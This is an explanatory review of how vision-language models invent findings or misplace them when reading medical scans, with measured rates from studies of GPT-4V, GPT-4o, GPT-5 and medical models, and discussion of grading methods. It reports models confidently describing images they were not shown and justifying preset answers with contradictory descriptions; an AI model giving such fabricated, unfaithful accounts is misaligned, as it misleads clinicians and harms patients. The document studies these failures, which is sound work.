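# Hallucinated Findings and Wrong Anatomical Locations in AI Reading of Medical Images: Measured Rates and Known Causes

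## How a multimodal model reads a scan, and how its errors are counted

Vision-language models are AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text. General-purpose ones, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions about anything from a street sign or a spreadsheet to a chest X-ray. Two of their errors on medical images matter a great deal to radiologists. A model can describe disease that is not in the scan, which researchers call a hallucinated or fabricated finding. It can also report a real finding in the wrong place, such as the left lung instead of the right.

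Published rates for these errors vary widely, partly because research teams count different things. In a Mayo Clinic review, *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) cite hallucination rates of 8% to 15%. They attribute the range to differences in method, with some studies recording only whether a hallucination occurred and others grading how serious it was. Rates are hard to interpret without knowing the model, the test images and the denominator.

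### The scans, and whose left is left

Radiologists call each type of scan an imaging modality. A radiograph, or ordinary X-ray, is a single flat projection of the body. CT takes X-rays from many angles and reconstructs a stack of cross-sections. MRI produces similar stacks with magnetic fields and radio waves, ultrasound builds its picture from echoes, and PET maps where a radioactive tracer collects.

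The chest radiograph is the most common radiology study in the world. X-rays pass through the patient and strike a detector, which produces a grid of pixels. According to the University of Saskatchewan's *Approach to Reviewing X-ray Imaging*, areas that let more X-rays through look dark, and areas that absorb or scatter them look white. Healthy lungs look dark because they are full of air. Consolidation, where fluid or other products of disease replace the air in part of a lung, looks white. So does a pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is air in that same space, and it leaves a dark region without the usual fine lung markings. If patients can stand, they normally have two views taken, one from back to front and one from the side. Those who cannot leave their beds get a single front view from a portable machine, and this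 view makes the heart look larger than it is.

Viewers see a front view as if they were facing the patient, so the patient's left side appears on the right side of the film. Training material from the anaesthetists' federation WFSA explains this and recommends checking first that the film is the intended way round. Radiographers put an R or L marker on the image, and the Saskatchewan chapter has students compare it with the anatomy by checking that the outline of the left ventricle lies in the left half of the chest. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* notes that digital markers, which staff can add after the exposure, have made incorrect and missing markers more common. In brain imaging, according to *Pipeline for Analyzing Lesions After Stroke (PALS)*, some files store the patient's left on the left of the image and others on the right, and one dataset can contain both.

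A model that names a side has to convert a position in the image into a position in the patient. Human radiologists also make laterality errors (confusing left and right) in their reports. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* lists the possible consequences, including amputation on the wrong side and removal of a patient's only working kidney.

### From pixels to words

*Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) describes a small system that takes in a frontal chest radiograph as an image of 512 by 512 pixels. The system divides the image into a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 patches, each 16 pixels on a side. An image encoder, a neural network already trained on a large collection of pictures, converts each patch into a vector, here a list of 384 numbers. The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch at the base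 of the lung can also reflect the curve of the diaphragm beside it. The language model receives these vectors instead of the pixels, and some detail is lost in the conversion.

The vectors are still the wrong length for the language model. This system uses GPT-2, an old, small model that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as 768 numbers. A projection layer multiplies each 384-number vector by a table of learned weights to produce one with 768 numbers. The language model can then process the 1,024 visual tokens in the same sequence as the words of a prompt.

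Then the language model writes. At each step it computes

P(next token | visual tokens, prompt, tokens written so far)

for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Once the model has written "There is a small left pleural", the word "effusion" is very likely whatever the film shows. Nothing in the basic loop compares the finished sentence with the image.

Larger models, such as Google's open medical model MedGemma, use the same basic design. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), MedGemma resizes images to 896 by 896 pixels and uses a 400-million-parameter encoder, which Google trained further on over 33 million pairs of medical images and text. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) reports that the encoder outputs 256 visual tokens per image. The same paper notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the encoder design of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so researchers who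 want to examine an encoder have to use open models.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish how their models divide images into patches. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6 Astra uses 32-pixel patches, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels needs 1,024 of them. Anthropic's *Vision* guide says Claude uses 28-pixel patches, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels needs 1,296 visual tokens. Neither company's models read a file's metadata. Hospital image files usually carry the body part and the patient's orientation in a header, and a model that sees only the picture has to work these out from the anatomy or a visible marker. Both companies also caution against using their models to read medical scans, the use tested in the rest of the literature. OpenAI calls its model unsuitable for specialised medical images such as CT scans, and Anthropic says it did not design Claude to interpret complex diagnostic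 scans such as CT or MRI. Both say their models are imprecise about location.

Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write intermediate steps before answering, such as listing the structures in the image, comparing the two lungs and weighing several diagnoses. The model generates these steps through the same loop described above, so each step joins the tokens written so far, and the answer depends on all of them. An early observation can therefore lead the model to the right diagnosis, or to a wrong one if it describes a shadow that isn't there. Because the visual tokens stay available throughout, the model can also correct an earlier mistake.

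### Four errors

A fabricated finding is an imaging finding that the model reports but that is not visible in the image it received, such as fluid around the left lung when the lungs are clear. An omission is a visible finding that the model does not report, such as a collapsed lung. A misidentification is an error about the image as a whole, such as calling a CT of the abdomen an MRI of the chest. In a mislocalisation, the model detects a real structure or abnormality but assigns it to the wrong organ, compartment, level or side, for example by placing a nodule from the right upper lobe in the left upper lobe.

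One reply can contain several of these errors. *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis* shows an abdominal CT with gallstones. GPT-4V, the first GPT-4 model to accept images, correctly named the type of scan and the body region but missed the gallstones and diagnosed a torn spleen with bleeding into the abdomen. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), GPT-5 received an X-ray study of a urinary tract in which the lower end of the left ureter ballooned into the bladder. It missed this and confidently reported multiple cysts.

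Researchers disagree on which errors count as hallucinations. *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of six models on chest radiographs, uses "hallucinate" for both fabrications and omissions but tallies them separately. Salehi and colleagues also count missed disease as hallucination. Separating the two is useful because a model can avoid one by committing the other. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (2026), two of the five models answered "no" all 864 times each was asked whether a chest film showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), so they reported no false cases but missed all 432 real ones.

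Location errors are even harder to classify. Suppose a patient has a cyst in the left kidney and the model reports it in the right kidney. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), an automatic method for comparing a model's report with a radiologist's, treats this as the same finding with one wrong attribute, its side. If the model puts the cyst in the spleen, RadMatch treats it as a different finding, so it counts one omission and one unsupported finding but no location error. Other graders have a separate category for wrong location, as in the GREEN grading prompt reproduced in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (2026). *Med-StepBench* (2026), by contrast with RadMatch, gives as its example of mislocalisation a model that reports kidneys in an image of the head and neck. Many readers would call that a fabrication, since the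 image contains no kidney.

### What the grader compares the answer with

Calling a finding fabricated requires a reference standard, which is the accepted truth about what the image shows. The primer *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists possible sources for this standard: tissue examined under a microscope, follow-up examinations, a different type of scan, the patient's later outcome, or the judgement of one or more expert readers.

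The easiest reference standard to obtain is the report that a radiologist wrote at the time. Hospitals have millions of these reports, but they can be wrong. Radiologists also write them to answer a clinical question and leave out much that they consider unimportant. Under RadMatch's rules, an abnormality that the report does not mention counts as absent, so a model that correctly identifies an old, healed rib fracture can be counted as having hallucinated it.

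Expert consensus is slower and usually better. In *Doctor's Orders*, radiologists read chest films independently on structured forms and met to settle disagreements, which arose for 203 of 477 patients (42.56%). If trained readers differ that often on a first reading, some of a model's apparent fabrications will be matters of opinion, and a single reader's verdict is an unreliable basis for a hallucination rate. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* gave its two consensus readers additional evidence from side views, earlier and later films, and CT scans.

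A stronger test, such as CT, is a better reference for what is wrong with the patient. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* checks the chest films of injured patients against CT reports from about the same time. But a CT can reveal a small pneumothorax that no one could see on the film. A model that mentions it by chance is then scored as correct, even though the finding was not visible in the image it received. A study of whether models describe images faithfully needs experts to read the same image the model received.

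That image is often a small part of the examination. A CT or MRI study can contain hundreds of slices, and a radiologist scrolls through them, adjusts the contrast and compares them with earlier scans. Many tests of general-purpose models instead supply one slice as an ordinary picture file. *Revolution or risk?* used images that "unequivocally visualized the key finding(s)", so GPT-4V did not have to search for the relevant slice. But a single slice can also be harder to read than the full study. A round white spot in the lung may be a nodule or a blood vessel in cross-section, and the neighbouring slices would show which. If the answer is graded against the report on the whole study, the model will also appear to have missed findings that are only on other slices.

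Exporting a slice from hospital files to JPEG also loses some image data, as *Evaluating ChatGPT-4V in chest CT diagnostics* acknowledges, and it fixes the contrast. CT measures a far wider range of densities than a screen can show in distinguishable greys, so the viewer selects part of that range, called a window. A soft-tissue window with a width of 350 units and a centre of 40 covers densities from −135 to 215, and everything outside that range turns solid black or white. A standard exported slice has only one window. MedGemma works around this limit by putting three windows (one for bone and lung, one for soft tissue, one for brain) into the red, green and blue channels of a single picture.

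*Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* reports that a single brain examination with several MRI sequences takes up 20,000 visual tokens or more. The paper's system condenses each sequence to 64 vectors before the language model reads it. Some newer models work with whole volumes. *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* presents CT-CHAT, which encodes an entire chest CT, and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding CT and MRI volumes to the training data of a model previously trained on single slices. Results from single slices do not carry over to these systems.

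### One reply, several error rates

The choice of denominator goes back to work on everyday photographs. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced two rates for computer-written captions: the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture, and the share of sentences that mention at least one such object. The two rates differ for the same captions, and this also happens in radiology.

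In an invented case, a chest film shows consolidation in the right lower lobe and nothing else, and the patient has pneumonia. The model's reply lists four findings: consolidation in the right lower lobe, a moderate pleural effusion on the left, a nodule in the left upper lobe, and a cervical rib, which is a usually harmless extra rib at the base of the neck. The reply also gives the correct diagnosis, pneumonia, although only the first of the four findings is real.

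| What the grader counts | Errors | Denominator | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a fabricated finding | 1 | 1 reply | 100% |
| Fabricated findings | 3 | 4 findings | 75% |
| Wrong diagnoses | 0 | 1 diagnosis | 0% |

All three rates are correct. If we added nine more replies, each with one real finding, no false ones and the right diagnosis, the rate per reply would drop to 10% and the rate per finding to 3 in 13, or 23%. The rate of wrong diagnoses would stay at zero. The rate per reply best shows how often a doctor will meet a false statement. The rate per finding shows how far to trust any one statement, but it depends on what counts as a finding. RadMatch includes normal findings, such as "no pneumothorax". Under a definition like that, a model can lower its error rate by adding safe, true statements. Adding four to the original reply would cut its rate from 75% to 37.5%.

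Grading only the diagnosis misses the most errors, because a model can choose the right multiple-choice answer and still describe the image wrongly. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports on models that appeared to settle on an answer first and then supply visual evidence for it. When the researchers swapped the image behind a question, a model would sometimes keep its answer and support it with a contradictory description. Several models, given a blank placeholder instead of a heart tracing, confidently described the tracing's features.

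Graders can also weight findings by how much they matter. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) assigns a weight of 1 to urgent findings, 0.5 to those that need action but not urgently, 0.25 to minor ones and 0 to expected, benign ones. Going by the paper's examples, the consolidation, the effusion and the nodule weigh 0.5 each and the cervical rib 0.25. In the pneumonia reply, the false findings therefore total 1.25 and the real one 0.5, an excess of 0.75. CRIMSON converts an excess A into a score of −A/(1 + A), here about −0.43. A blank report that called the film normal would have scored 0, so by this measure the radiologist would have done better to start from an empty template, even though the model got the diagnosis right.

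### Why normal images need their own rate

When an image is normal, every abnormality the model reports is a fabrication, and omissions and location errors cannot occur. The fabrication rate per reported finding is not useful here, because it is 100% if the model reports any abnormality and undefined if it reports none. The useful measure is the share of normal images on which the model reports an abnormality.

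When a test set mixes normal and abnormal images, the overall fabrication rate depends on the proportion of each. A model that fabricates something on 60% of normal films and 20% of abnormal ones would have an overall rate of 24% if one film in ten were normal, and 56% if nine in ten were. Researchers often assemble test sets from interesting cases, so the overall rate on such a set may be a poor guide to the rate in a clinic where many patients have nothing wrong.

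Five of the six models in *HalluCXR* fabricated disease when interpreting a normal chest radiograph, and the most severe errors occurred on normal films. *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis* also separates normal and abnormal images, and it breaks the results down by type of scan. GPT-4V was right about 17 of 22 normal radiographs but only 1 of 37 normal ultrasound images. CRIMSON has a special scoring rule for cases where the reference report is normal. A reply with no false findings gets the full score of 1, and any false finding with a weight above zero pushes the score below 0.

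### Med-HallMark and the grading of severity

*Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) was an early attempt to grade medical hallucinations by seriousness. It introduced a benchmark called Med-HallMark, which uses images from four public collections and answers reviewed by three doctors. Some of its questions have a false premise, such as one about heart abnormalities on a CT that does not include the heart. The paper's counts for each question type add up to 7,341 samples, but a later review, *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026), gives more than 20,000.

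Med-HallMark sorts errors into five levels and gives each a fixed score, on a scale where a correct statement scores 1.0. Inventing disease on a normal image is "catastrophic" and scores 0. Inventing an additional lesion on an abnormal image is "critical" and scores 0.2. Errors of size, shape, number or location are "attribute" errors and score 0.4. Errors prompted by a misleading question score 0.6, and mistakes about the type of scan are "minor" and score 0.8.

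The scale distinguishes normal from abnormal images, but its fixed values are crude, giving 0.4 both to a nodule placed a few centimetres off and to a tumour placed in the wrong kidney. Baharoon and colleagues instead grade location errors by their consequences. They count a finding placed in the wrong lung as a significant error, and "apical" written for "lateral" within one lobe as negligible.

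A second problem is that Med-HallMark scores a report by averaging over its sentences, so a report with nine correct sentences and one invented tumour on a normal film scores 0.9. Sentences that say little also raise the average. The paper correctly counts "The rib cage, lungs, and heart are clearly visible" as free of hallucination, and gives this as the reason that models scored higher on writing reports than on answering questions. MiniGPT-4, a small open model, had the highest report score, 0.88, but scored 0.38 on the questions and answered only 9% of them correctly.

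## GPT-4V and GPT-4o on emergency department images

Dana Brin and colleagues at Sheba Medical Center in Israel asked GPT-4V what it saw in each of 230 images from their emergency department, all from the first week of October 2023. Their paper, *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis*, came out in August 2024, and researchers testing newer models were still comparing results with it in November 2026. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4V several times. Its error rates are a baseline from 2023 and cannot be used to judge current models, especially those that reason before answering, because GPT-4V had no such mode.

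### Clear cases and one prompt

A senior radiologist and a second-year resident reviewed the week's examinations together and kept only cases that a first-year resident would typically diagnose. The original report also had to contain a definite, high-confidence diagnosis, which excluded cases such as poor-quality chest films of patients lying down or a doubtful bowel obstruction. The final set had 230 images, of which 119 showed disease and 111 were normal. It included 53 chest radiographs, 103 CT images (47 of the abdomen and pelvis, 43 of the head, 13 of the spine) and 74 ultrasound images (46 of the kidney, 18 of the testicles, 10 of the right upper abdomen).

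The researchers sent each image to GPT-4V through OpenAI's API. The prompt described the task as part of a study of image recognition in healthcare and included the instruction "Identify the condition and describe key findings in the image." The model had to fill in labelled fields for the type of scan, the body region and the pathology, and could enter "normal" for the pathology. It received no information about the patient's symptoms, age or medical history. The radiologist and the resident who had chosen the images then graded the replies together.

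GPT-4V sometimes declined to interpret an image or answered "unknown". Brin and colleagues excluded 9 such replies from their percentages for the type of scan, 13 for the region and 14 for the pathology. The exclusions make little difference, since counting the 14 pathology replies as failures would lower pathology accuracy from 35.2% to 33.0%.

### Results by type of scan

GPT-4V named the type of scan correctly all 221 times it answered. It named the right body region for 189 of 217 images (87.1%) and correctly identified the disease, or correctly called the image normal, for 76 of 216 (35.2%). Brin and colleagues counted a hallucination in 101 of 216 images (46.8%).

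| GPT-4V, images from October 2023 | CT | Radiograph | Ultrasound | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan right | 101/101 | 52/52 | 68/68 | 221/221 |
| Body region right | 98/101 (97%) | 52/52 (100%) | 39/64 (61%) | 189/217 (87%) |
| Diseased image, right disease | 19/53 (36%) | 17/29 (59%) | 5/29 (17%) | 41/111 (37%) |
| Normal image, called normal | 17/46 (37%) | 17/22 (77%) | 1/37 (3%) | 35/105 (33%) |
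| Diseased image, hallucination | 24/53 (45%) | 5/29 (17%) | 11/29 (38%) | 40/111 (36%) |
| Normal image, hallucination | 27/46 (59%) | 5/22 (23%) | 29/37 (78%) | 61/105 (58%) |

The two hallucination rows count different errors. On a normal image, a hallucination was an invented disease, such as bleeding inside the skull on a normal head CT. On a diseased image, it meant the model named the wrong disease. Some of those answers were inventions, like the torn spleen it reported on the CT with gallstones. Others may have been misreadings of a real abnormality, and the published counts do not separate the two.

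GPT-4V failed on 70 diseased images. It named the wrong disease on 40 and called 18 normal, and Brin and colleagues attributed the other 12 to a wrong body region. Subtracting the columns shows that all 12 were ultrasound images. One showed a right kidney swollen with trapped urine (hydronephrosis), but GPT-4V gave the region as the pelvis and the disease as gallstones. Brin and colleagues counted this as a region error, so the nonexistent gallstones are not among the 101 hallucinations. Nine normal images, seven of them ultrasound, are also missing from both the correct answers and the hallucinations, probably for the same reason. The number of images with an invented disease could therefore be somewhat higher than 101.

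Ultrasound had the lowest accuracy for both body region and pathology. GPT-4V recognised testicular anatomy in only 1 of 15 images, and those 14 failures make up more than half of its 25 region errors on ultrasound. It identified the pathology correctly in 7.7% of testicular images and 4.7% of kidney images (consistent with 1 of 13 and 2 of 43). A CT slice shows a whole cross-section of the body, with the spine and ribs as landmarks, while an ultrasound frame shows only a small patch of tissue. The person holding the probe knows where it is, but GPT-4V did not have that information.

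Twelve of the diagnoses counted as correct, ten on radiographs and two on CT, came with a description that was wrong about the meaning or location of the finding. The published example is a chest radiograph with white patches in both lungs, more prominent on the left. GPT-4V described whitening only on the right and wrongly reported that the structures in the middle of the chest had shifted to the left. The answer still counted as correct because GPT-4V had identified the whitening and listed reasonable causes. GPT-4V correctly diagnosed 17 of the 29 diseased radiographs, but both the diagnosis and the description were correct for only 7 (24%). For all 111 diseased images, the count falls from 41 to 29 (26%).

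### How far to trust these rates

The prompt refers to "the condition", as if there had to be one, which may have made GPT-4V more likely to report disease. But the same prompt was used for every image, and the results by type of scan suggest that the wording explains only part of the problem. On radiographs, GPT-4V answered "normal" for 24 of 51 images, close to the true number of 22, although 7 of those 24 showed disease. On ultrasound, it answered "normal" for 2 of 66 images, when 37 were normal.

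Choosing clear cases by hand probably made the test easier than ordinary emergency work, which includes many poor films and borderline findings. But GPT-4V did not receive the reason for each patient's visit, which a radiologist would normally know. Brin and colleagues mention this limitation. Clinical text can help or mislead a model, so it is hard to guess whether leaving it out improved or worsened the results.

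The grading has weaknesses too. Two people who knew the cases graded jointly, so we don't know how often independent graders would have agreed. Some groups are also small. With 22 normal radiographs, the 23% hallucination rate is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 43%.

Brin and colleagues' 87.1% score for location is of limited use for measuring wrong locations, because it covers only the body region of the whole image. "Chest" was right for any chest film, wherever in the chest the model put the pneumonia. Every radiograph in the set was a chest film, which could easily explain the perfect score on radiographs. The study gives no separate rate for left-right errors. They are included in the twelve faulty descriptions, along with errors of meaning, and perhaps also in answers that were wrong for other reasons.

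### The preprint of November 2023

Brin and colleagues posted a first version in November 2023 that covered 52 images instead of 230, and some of its results were quite different. GPT-4V got the anatomical region wrong in all 16 ultrasound images, compared with 25 of 64 in the published version. In the first version, GPT-4V identified 11 of 36 diseases (30.5%) and hallucinated in 19 of 52 images (36.5%), including 13 of the 16 ultrasound images but only 1 of 15 radiographs.

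The setup changed between the preprint and the published version. For the preprint, the researchers used OpenAI's web interface, and the prompt ended after asking the model to identify the condition and describe the findings, with no template and no "normal" option. The preprint also put 9 of its 52 images in a separate category for a disease that the model "identifies differently", while the published version counts a wrong disease as a hallucination. Combining the preprint's hallucinations and wrong diseases gives at most 28 of 52 images, or 54%, since one image could contain both errors. The rise from 36.5% to 46.8% is therefore no evidence that the model got worse. The two versions should not be treated as independent confirmations either, because the smaller set of images may overlap with the larger one.

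The preprint describes the errors in more detail. GPT-4V mistook normal testicular structures for kidney or liver disease six times. It reported bladder problems three times on CT images that showed something else, such as fluid in the abdomen or cancer that had spread. In one case it missed a blocked small bowel and described a bladder that was not in the image. On radiographs, the authors saw a tendency towards "over-diagnosis and mislocalization of opacities" (abnormal white areas), with three instances in 15 films. That is the only explicit count of misplaced findings in either version, and it combines them with invented ones.

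### If one image in ten were abnormal

About half of the images in the published study showed disease. Applying GPT-4V's published error rates for each group to 100 abnormal and 900 normal images gives an estimate of the errors it would make in a setting where most patients have nothing wrong.

| GPT-4V's answer | 100 abnormal images | 900 normal images |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease | 37 | 0 |
| Wrong or invented disease | 36 | 523 |
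| "Normal" | 16 | 300 |
| Other errors, mostly region | 11 | 77 |

The model would name a disease 37 + 36 + 523 = 596 times and be right 37 times, which is 6%. In the study's own mix of images the same calculation gives 41 right labels out of 142, or 29%. The general formula is

share of disease labels that are right = p·r / (p·(r + w) + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of abnormal images, r and w are the rates of right and wrong diseases on abnormal images, and f is the rate of invented disease on normal ones. Here p = 0.1, r = 41/111, w = 40/111 and f = 61/105.

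A disease label would be almost worthless for judging whether an image showed any abnormality. Of the 596 images with a disease label, 73 (12%) would be abnormal, compared with 10% of all images. A "normal" label would be slightly more useful, raising the chance that the image was normal from 90% to 95%.

The calculation assumes that the rates on normal and abnormal images would stay the same if the mix changed, that the new images would be as clear as the hand-picked ones, and that the normal and abnormal groups would each keep the study's proportions of CT, radiographs and ultrasound. It leaves out the images for which GPT-4V declined to answer, and it assumes that none of the 88 "other errors" included a disease label. If all of them did, the share of correct labels would drop to about 5%. The share varies much more by type of scan. With one abnormal image in ten, about 21% of disease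 labels would be correct for radiographs alone, 6% for CT and 2% for ultrasound.

For some types of emergency scan, it is reasonable to assume that one in ten shows an abnormality. In *Evaluating head CT referral quality and appropriateness in an Italian emergency department*, 92% of 2,908 head CTs were negative for urgent brain findings, and *Concurrent emergency head and cervical spine CT utilization* cites published series in which 2% to 8% of neck scans showed a fracture. One in ten is much too low for other scans, such as chest films of patients with fever and breathing trouble, where more than half may show something in the lungs.

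### GPT-4o on abdominal CT

OpenAI released GPT-4o, its next model that could read images, in May 2024. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but keep it available to developers at that time. In *Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4o Compared to Radiology Residents*, Tanyeri, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 45 emergency abdominal CT cases from a Turkish university hospital. Two radiologists chose 243 slices, four to seven per case, to show the important findings, and adjusted the contrast as needed. They graded 15 cases each as easy, moderate and difficult. Every patient had an emergency condition, so the test included no normal scans.

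GPT-4o received each case twice, in separate sessions. The first prompt included the patient's complaint, physical examination and laboratory results along with the slices, and asked for a single diagnosis. GPT-4o was right in 82% of cases. Six radiology residents given the same slices and clinical information scored between 76% and 89%. Tanyeri and colleagues found no significant difference between the model and the residents, but 45 cases are too few to establish that they are equally accurate, since an observed 82% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 69% to 91%.

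The second prompt contained only the slices, the patient's age and sex, and the question "What emergency radiological findings do you identify in the provided CT sections?" The radiologists counted a finding as a hallucination if nothing on the slices corresponded to it, and left it out if the slices could neither confirm nor exclude it. The hallucination rate was 75% overall. It was 72% in easy cases, 75% in moderate ones and 78% in difficult ones, but these differences were not statistically significant. Tanyeri and colleagues do not give the number of findings, so it is unclear whether the overall 75% is a share of all findings or an average over cases.

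GPT-4o's diagnoses, 82% of which were correct, and its findings, about three quarters of which were invented, came from different prompts. Nobody graded the findings the model might have given to support its diagnoses, so the study does not show that it reached correct diagnoses while inventing most of its evidence. The prompt for findings was also worded as if each case had more than one emergency finding, which may have encouraged the model to list more than it could see.

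A likelier explanation for the gap is that GPT-4o's answers depended heavily on the clinical information. One patient with an inflamed gallbladder had pain in the right upper abdomen, fever, a raised inflammation marker and Murphy's sign, which is pain on pressing over the gallbladder while the patient breathes in. Another, with a groin hernia, had a swelling in the groin that could be pushed back and got worse on coughing. A doctor could diagnose both without looking at a scan. Other cases were harder to guess, such as a twisted ovary in a woman with sudden pain and normal blood tests. The researchers did not test GPT-4o on the clinical information alone, so they could not measure how much the images contributed. Such a comparison is feasible, since *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* tested GPT-5 with and without CT images, although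 the task was to predict how patients would recover.

The 75% is also not directly comparable to Brin's 46.8%, because one is a share of findings and the other is a share of images.

### Other emergency tests, up to late 2026

Several groups have tested GPT-4o on a single emergency diagnosis. In *Where Are We Now?*, a comparison of models on head CT, GPT-4o detected 61.0% of bleeds inside the skull and reported bleeding in 42.5% of the scans that had none. A medical student detected 42.5% of the bleeds but reported bleeding in only 5.5% of the scans without any. Ağaçkiran and Ağaçkiran, in *Comparison of GPT-4 omni and physicians for accurate evaluation*, found GPT-4o about as accurate as emergency medicine residents on X-rays of injured limbs, but less accurate than specialists. It did worse on dislocations than on fractures.

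*New frontiers in radiologic interpretation* tested GPT-4o on 172 chest films from emergency patients who all had a pneumothorax. GPT-4o gave the right answer on all three attempts for 69.6% of patients over 12 and for 20.8% of the younger ones. Because there were no normal films, the test could not measure fabricated findings, and a model that always answered "pneumothorax" would have scored 100%.

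Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs*, included 190 normal films and 190 with a pneumothorax, and asked only whether a pneumothorax was present. ChatGPT-5 reported one on 2% to 4% of the normal films, depending on the prompt, but missed about 40% of the real ones. When it did find one, it named the correct side more than 96% of the time. In Brin's study, GPT-4V reported disease on 23% of normal chest films. The newer model may well be better, but its task was also easier, because it was asked about only one disease and so had fewer ways to report a false finding. Wang and colleagues also excluded films with other lung disease or visible tubes, which might have confused the model.

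Results were less reassuring in a study of consecutive patients. *Multimodal Large Language Model for Fracture Detection in Emergency Orthopedic Trauma* (Erginoğlu, Ülgen and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on the X-rays of 1,136 patients whom emergency doctors had referred to orthopaedics, after excluding those with implants, several injuries, poor images or incomplete records. The prompt named the body part and asked whether there was an acute fracture. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 33.2%, but its counts give about 27% (144 false alarms among 528 patients without a fracture), and it doesn't explain the difference. ChatGPT-5 also missed 184 fractures, most of them cracks where the bone had not moved out of place.

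GPT-5 did better on stroke. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-5 in Detecting and Localizing Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Gökçen, Kuşdoğan and colleagues (2026) gave it four diffusion-weighted MRI slices from each of 220 emergency patients, half of whom had a stroke. Fresh strokes look bright on these images. GPT-5 found all 110 strokes and named the correct arterial territory for 100 of them. Doctors who knew the diagnosis had picked the slices where the stroke was most visible, which made the task easier.

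The same model reported a stroke in 18 of the 110 patients without one. In 12 of those 18 cases it had misread brightness at the back of the skull, where this type of MRI often produces artefacts. Six of the 18 reports also contained statements about bleeding, swelling or displacement of the brain, none of which these images can show. In the balanced sample, 86% of the model's stroke diagnoses were right. Gökçen and colleagues calculated that among all 990 eligible patients, of whom 11% had a stroke, the same error rates would produce about 144 false alarms for 110 real strokes. Only 43% of the stroke diagnoses would then be right, compared with 6% for GPT-4V.

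*From Anatomy to Pathology* (Fettahoğlu, Ak and colleagues, July 2026) is the closest successor to Brin's ultrasound test. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, in its Thinking variant, on 92 ultrasound images of the kind emergency doctors take at the bedside. Given only the image, the model identified the anatomy fully correctly in 47.8% of cases and the pathology in 35.9%. It reported disease on 19 of 34 normal images (56%), compared with 29 of 37 (78%) for GPT-4V. The comparison is loose because the images came from textbooks and the grading of anatomy was stricter, requiring all the key structures rather than just the region. The textbooks may also have been in the model's training data, which would inflate its score.

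Fettahoğlu and colleagues then repeated the test, adding a short code for where on the body the probe had been. The rate of fully correct anatomy rose to 82.6%, but the rate of fully correct pathology rose only to 48.9%, and the model still reported disease on 16 of the 34 normal images. So a good part of the model's trouble with anatomy on ultrasound comes from not knowing where the image was taken, as the testicular images had suggested. Inventing disease is a separate problem that the code did much less to reduce.

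Published hallucination rates can be far lower for models built for medicine, though they depend heavily on how hallucination is defined. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on chest films from 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three chest radiologists, who did not know the source of each report, found hallucinations in 0.3% to 17.4% of reports, depending on the model, and in 0.1% of those by the hospital's radiologists. The best model was AIRead, a commercial product from a company that employs some of the study's authors. The reviewers rated 84.5% of its reports as acceptable with at most minor changes, compared with 74.3% for the hospital's radiologists, who worked through a nationwide doctors' strike for part of the study period.

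This study defined a hallucination as information that no one could get from a single front view, such as a comparison with an earlier film or a measurement in centimetres. It counted a report of pneumonia in a healthy lung as a detection error instead. AIRead had a hallucination rate of 0.3%, but it reported a lung opacity in 65 of the 221 patients whose CT showed none.

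## How often models invent findings

Outside the emergency department, the most direct counts of invented findings come from radiologists at University Hospital Aachen in Germany. They tested GPT-4V in late 2023 and seven other models about a year later. Both times they asked almost the same questions about single images from across the hospital. Other groups have since tested newer models, but most of these groups count something different.

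### Two tests in Aachen

In *Revolution or risk?*, Marc Huppertz and colleagues gave GPT-4V 206 images: 60 radiographs, 60 CT slices, 60 MRI slices and 26 angiograms (X-ray images of blood vessels). The model read each image twice between October 2023 and January 2024. It first received only the image and the question "What is the most likely diagnosis?" For the second reading, the researchers added the type of scan and the patient's age, sex and main complaint, then asked which finding had led to the diagnosis.

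The radiologists counted 258 fabricated findings in the 412 replies, or about 63 per 100 replies. It isn't clear whether one reply could contribute several, but probably few did, because the radiologists judged that the findings GPT-4V described were visible in 159 cases. That leaves 253 cases, close to the number of fabricated findings.

Most of the fabrications (225) could have appeared on that kind of image, such as an enlarged heart on a chest film. The other 33 were impossible, as a broken wrist on a chest film would be. GPT-4V mistook a normal CT image of a healthy 30-year-old woman for a foot radiograph and diagnosed a bunion. When the prompt identified the image as a CT, it described a bony growth on the foot instead. Any doctor would notice such an error, but the possible fabrications are harder to catch because they tend to fit the rest of the reply. In 191 of the 206 second readings,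 the radiologists judged that the finding GPT-4V cited could plausibly support its diagnosis.

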